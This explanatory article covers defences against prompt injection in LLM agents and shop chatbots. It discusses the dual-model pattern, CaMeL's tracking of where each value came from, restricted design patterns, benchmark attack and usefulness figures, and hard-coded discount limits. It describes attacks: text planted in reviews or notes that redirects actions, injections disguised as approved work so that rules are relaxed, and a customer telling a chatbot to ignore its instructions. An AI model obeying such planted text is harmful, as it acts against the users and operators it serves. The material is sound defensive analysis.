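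Both problems are smaller when approvals are rare and the reviewer sees facts from the operator's records. If a shop's software grants discounts up to 10% and refuses those above 25%, the owner has to review only the requests in between. The approval screen should show the customer's order history from the database, because a summary by the chatbot could repeat the story that misled it. In Project Vend, for example, the AI supervisor got its account of the forged board papers from the agent it was supervising. Approval still takes time. The British shop relied on its chatbot while the owner was away overnight, so a customer who asked at midnight would have had to wait until morning.

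Logging can reveal some of the attacks that get past the other controls. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's input, output and tool calls. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If a shop's chatbot requests a 15% discount code, then 25%, then 80% within an hour, the shop has an early warning, provided a program or person is monitoring the log.

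### Two models and a controller

Under the strict privilege rule, an agent that reads untrusted text loses most of its tools. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed keeping the tools by dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

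Suppose a customer asks the camping shop's chatbot what reviewers think of a stove in wind:

1. The privileged model requests a search of the reviews. The controller runs it, stores the results under the name VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that VAR1 exists.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the actual reviews to the quarantined model and stores its summary as VAR2.
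3. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the customer reads the summary.

The prankster's planted request reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot post anything. The privileged model has the posting tool, but it has received only two names in place of the reviews' contents. If the quarantined model's answer has to be one of a few fixed categories, such as "positive" or "negative", the controller can check it and safely pass it on. For any less restricted text, the controller must give the privileged model only a name that stands in for it.

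The guarantee covers the choice of actions, as long as the controller never leaks untrusted text to the privileged model. The summary can still be false, or contain a link that sends private data to an outsider when someone clicks it, so Willison would allow links only to approved sites. The pattern also assumes the user is trustworthy, and fails if someone persuades the user to paste in a stranger's text. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could undo the protection.

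### Tracking where each value came from

Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found another gap. In their example, as Willison recounts it, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to read the notes, extract the address and document name, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the wrong person even though every step of the plan runs as intended.

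Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking the origin of each value. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it. If S(x) is the set of sources behind a value x, and the program computes y from x₁ to xₙ, then

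$$S(y) = S(x_1) \cup S(x_2) \cup \dots \cup S(x_n)$$

The address inherits the notes' tag and keeps it through every later step of the program. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. An email policy might allow any recipient the user has already approved and require confirmation for others. The interpreter would then send the email without asking if Bob's real address is on the approved list, but would stop and ask the user if planted text had substituted a stranger's address.

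This is a much stronger guarantee than a detector's, because rewording the planted text doesn't change its tag. It holds if the interpreter works, the policies are right and the user's own request is trustworthy. Someone has to write and update those policies, and the confirmations bring back some of the approval fatigue. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two leaks in CaMeL. A program's visible behaviour can depend on a private value, so an observer may learn something about that value even if it never leaves the system. CaMeL doesn't try to prevent harm done only through words, such as a misleading summary.

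Some tasks conflict with the design, which is meant to keep outside text from determining an agent's actions. If a user tells an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the list has to determine those actions. CaMeL handles this by having the user approve the action, but an attacker can try to deceive the user too.

### Narrower jobs, simpler protection

An agent with one narrow job can often do without most of this machinery. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which restricted agents can. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

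| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list | Requests that nobody foresaw fail |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Alter the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email | The agent can't change course after reading something |
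| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns an answer in a fixed form | Falsify the answer for the attacker's own document | Only answers that fit the form survive |
| Dual model | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text | Falsify a value the second model extracts | More parts to build, and a planner that can't read the material |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Alter data inside the program, unless a policy prevents it | The model has to plan the whole task in advance |
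| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query | The reply can't respond to what the user said |

Map-reduce would suit the stove reviews. A separate model would process each review and record only whether the reviewer found the stove good value, easy to use and reliable in wind, and ordinary code would count the answers. If 120 of 200 reviewers found it reliable in wind, its score for wind is 60%. The prankster can add one favourable answer, which raises the score to 60.2%, but could have done the same by writing an ordinary enthusiastic review. The shopper loses any detail that doesn't fit the form, such as a remark that the stove works in wind only with a particular pot.

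Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also analyze a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot. They consider its help pages fairly safe because employees write them, provided that the chatbot's search leaves out product reviews. The chatbot should perform only actions that customers could take themselves on the website, such as returning an order, and only after verifying who they are. To keep the conversation on furniture, the shop could use a classifier that accepts or rejects each message, but a customer can slip an unrelated request into a message about sofas. A list of permitted requests is stricter but would also reject honest customers' questions that don't resemble anything on it.

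### The cost in completed tasks

These designs resist attack much better than detectors do, at least in tests on AgentDojo. Ma and colleagues let an automated attacker adapt to an agent running on GPT-4o mini. The attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time against the agent with no defence and 28.0% against the detector PIGuard. It succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of privilege rules, and 6.4% against DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a plan derived from the user's request.

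DRIFT's rate had been 2.6% against fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues explain that DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, so an attacker can try to mislead that model too. CaMeL, which checks the origin of values, was the most effective of the ten defences overall. But on four of the five models, it also reduced the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks more than any other defence did.

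The loss varies greatly between designs and between tests of the same design:

| Design and model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| CaMeL, OpenAI's o3 | 84% | 77% |
| DRIFT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 45.6% |
| Progent, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The first row gives CaMeL's original results, in which no injection of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than simple filters. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That is plausible for failures caused by badly written programs, but better programming won't help with tasks whose next step depends on what a stranger has written.

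The last row comes from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, a 2026 study by LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools for agents. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. LaunchSafe then disguised the planted requests as already approved work, to try to get the model that updates Progent's rules to relax them. The rate fell further, to 2.6%, perhaps because the gentler wording was also less likely to make the agent comply. The test covered one small model, eight user tasks in each of three settings and one kind of adaptive attack, so it is modest evidence that Progent would withstand a determined attacker.

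Protection also required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced usefulness much less, by at most seven percentage points, but they measured this with no attack under way, whereas LaunchSafe's agents were under attack. LaunchSafe also used the small Qwen model to write Progent's rules, while Progent's designers had used GPT-4o, and poor rules could easily block legitimate work.

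Some of the security comes from agents doing less. When a user's request was very vague, Progent and DRIFT often allowed only tools that read information. This kept an attacker from changing anything, but it also kept the agent from completing the user's task. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, also found that Progent, CaMeL and DRIFT had problems assigning permissions and blocked too much legitimate work.

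The least favourable result comes from *INFUSE* (2026), which tested agents that work through a computer's command line. Neither Progent nor a simplified version of CaMeL reduced attacks by a clearly measurable amount, and Progent cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usefulness data. Models with *Meta-SecAlign*'s training resisted attacks better. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL. The setting probably matters too, because a command line is in effect one tool that can do almost anything, so a rule about which tools an agent may use restricts very little. A shop's chatbot with three specific tools is much easier to confine.

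Nobody has yet tested these systems as severely as Nasr and colleagues tested the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacker in Ma and colleagues' experiments didn't know which defence it faced. An attacker who fully knew CaMeL's policies might find a harmful action they permit, and a careless policy would make that easy.

### When the misleading text comes from the customer

CaMeL and the dual-model pattern protect a user from third parties. They treat the user's request as trustworthy because the agent works for the user. This assumption fits a personal assistant that reads its owner's email well, but a shop's chatbot serves customers, whose interests may conflict with the shop's.

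CaMeL could fail to stop the father who wants money off a tent. Suppose the camping shop used it and gave its chatbot a tool for issuing discount codes. His message about his daughter's first trip would go straight to the privileged model as the trusted request. If that model wrote a program that issued a 15% discount code, the interpreter would trace every value to the user or the model's own plan. A policy that restricts only third-party text would therefore let the code through.

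Customers' messages have to be able to trigger some actions, such as returns and bookings, or the chatbot would be useless for service. The shop therefore can't prevent misuse just by labelling the messages as untrusted, because that would stop them from triggering any action. For returns, the shop can limit the chatbot to what the customer may already do on the website. A discount is different because only the shop may grant one, and it has delegated part of that decision to a model that customers can influence.

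The remaining protection is a rule the model can't change. The shop decides in advance how much it is willing to give away, stores that limit in ordinary software, and gives the chatbot no tool for changing it. Customers then can't raise the limit by arguing with the chatbot. This recreates in software the control that OpenAI describes for human workers.

### A 10% limit in practice

Suppose the camping shop lets its sales chatbot propose any discount but programs its software to reject any code above 10%. The father asks for help with the price of a £200 tent. The model outputs a request for a 15% code. The software rejects it and returns a result to the context window that includes the maximum. The model then requests a 10% code, which the software creates, and the father pays £180.

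The order of these steps matters. The model should request the code before it replies, because if it has already told the father that he can have 15%, the rejection comes too late to prevent the promise. The checkout also needs a check of its own, since a customer might combine two codes. If L is the total list price of an order and P is the price after every discount, the checkout accepts the order only when

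$$P \ge 0.9L$$

The shop can then lose at most a tenth of an order's list price in discounts, whatever the customer says. On an order the size of the British customer's, that is about £800 instead of £6,400.

| What happens | Does the limit stop it? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot requests a code for 15% or 80% | Yes |
| The chatbot invents a code and the customer enters it | Yes, because the checkout has no record of it |
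| A customer combines two valid 10% codes | Only if the checkout tests the final price |
| Every customer learns to ask for 10% | No |
| The chatbot adds a free stove through another tool | No, unless that tool has a limit too |
| The chatbot promises 80% off in words | No |
| The chatbot describes a refund rule that doesn't exist | No |

The discounts in the fourth row can become expensive. If 1,000 customers each buy a £200 tent and all get the maximum discount, the shop gives up £20,000, though no single sale looks wrong. Single-use codes at least stop customers from sharing them the way Project Vend's customers did, and a monthly discount budget caps the total.

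False promises are harder to contain. The British shop's website rejected the invented code, but the customer could still base a claim on the chatbot's promise, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada. A limit customers can't see also does little to counter Hinojosa's argument for apparent authority.

The shop can reduce the number of such promises by having software, rather than the model, write the offer. The model would request a discount, and the customer would see a separate box with the code, final price and expiry date, all taken from the checkout. A notice could explain that only offers in the box are valid. A filter could also hold back any reply that mentions a percentage above ten. It would catch "80% off" but miss "yours for a fifth of the price", so it is useful only as an additional safeguard.

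Context minimisation goes further. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to inject an instruction to give a large discount. The system turns the message into a database query for current offers and then removes the message, so the model writes its answer from the query's result alone. In the camping shop, the father's story could no longer affect the sentence about the price. But the reply also couldn't wish his daughter a good trip, and some shops would rather have an occasional argument about a discount than lose that.

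Like the ordinary-code check in *TACT-Bench*, the limit should rarely hinder honest customers. But programmers can make mistakes in ordinary code, as Meta's missing or broken address check showed. The shop should test its limit by requesting an 11% code and confirming that both the software and the checkout reject it.

### How Nibble sets its limits

Nibble, a British company, sells a chatbot that negotiates prices for online shops. In July 2024 a London software engineer, George McGowan, told it to ignore its instructions and sell him a £940 mattress for £500. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *To get a discount from this mattress company* that the chatbot refused and made a counteroffer. McGowan eventually got the mattress for £870, a discount of about 7%, and another person who joined in got the price down to £862.

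Other people also tried to trick the chatbot, and Nibble's co-founder Jamie Ettedgui said none had succeeded. Ettedgui has a product to sell, but the two prices customers posted are close together, as one would expect if the shop had set a firm minimum.

Digital Commerce 360 reports that the furniture retailer Industry West, a Nibble customer, authorises a maximum discount for each product. When a shopper and the chatbot agree on a price, the system creates a unique code that expires within 48 hours. Nibble's listing in the app store of BigCommerce, which provides software for online shops, states that generative AI helps write the replies while the product keeps "control over negotiation parameters". Nibble's chief executive, Rosie Bailey, says the company uses its own models for the chat and generative AI only in specific places.

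These descriptions show that the retailer sets the limit outside the conversation, but not which component enforces it. Most likely, ordinary software compares each proposed price with the retailer's number, but Nibble hasn't published its code, so a buyer of the software would do well to ask.

An Industry West shopper told the chatbot that she had bought four bar stools a few years earlier, liked them, and wanted a fifth for less. It agreed to a discount within its range. Her request was almost the same as the father's, but nothing went wrong, because the chatbot is meant to be open to persuasion within a limit that the retailer had already decided it could afford.

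The retailer also found that a percentage limit on discounts was not always enough. It switched the chatbot off during a holiday sale because the sale price was already the lowest it would offer. It would also like the system to consider profit margins, since a 35% discount may be affordable on some products but not others.

### What a small operator can afford

Industry West has about 50 employees, and connecting Nibble to its shop took one day. Nibble charges 2% of the sales attributed to it, or £3.60 on a £180 tent. CaMeL would be much more work for a small shop, which would have to find someone to adapt the interpreter, write policies for each tool and keep them up to date. The shop would also pay for almost three times as many tokens.

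Most small shops don't need that. A chatbot that answers questions from the shop's own help pages, looks up orders for logged-in customers and offers discounts up to a fixed limit reads hardly any text from strangers. The shop can leave product reviews out of the chatbot's search, tie the order tool to the customer's login and set the discount limit at the checkout. These measures require little or no extra language model use, so they add almost nothing to the cost of each conversation.

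Small operators are more likely to be limited by the products they rent. If a chatbot service has no setting for the maximum discount, or gives the model access to every order in the shop, the operator may not be able to add the missing check. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. An operator who can't set a firm limit on discounts can still let the chatbot answer questions and leave discounts to a person.
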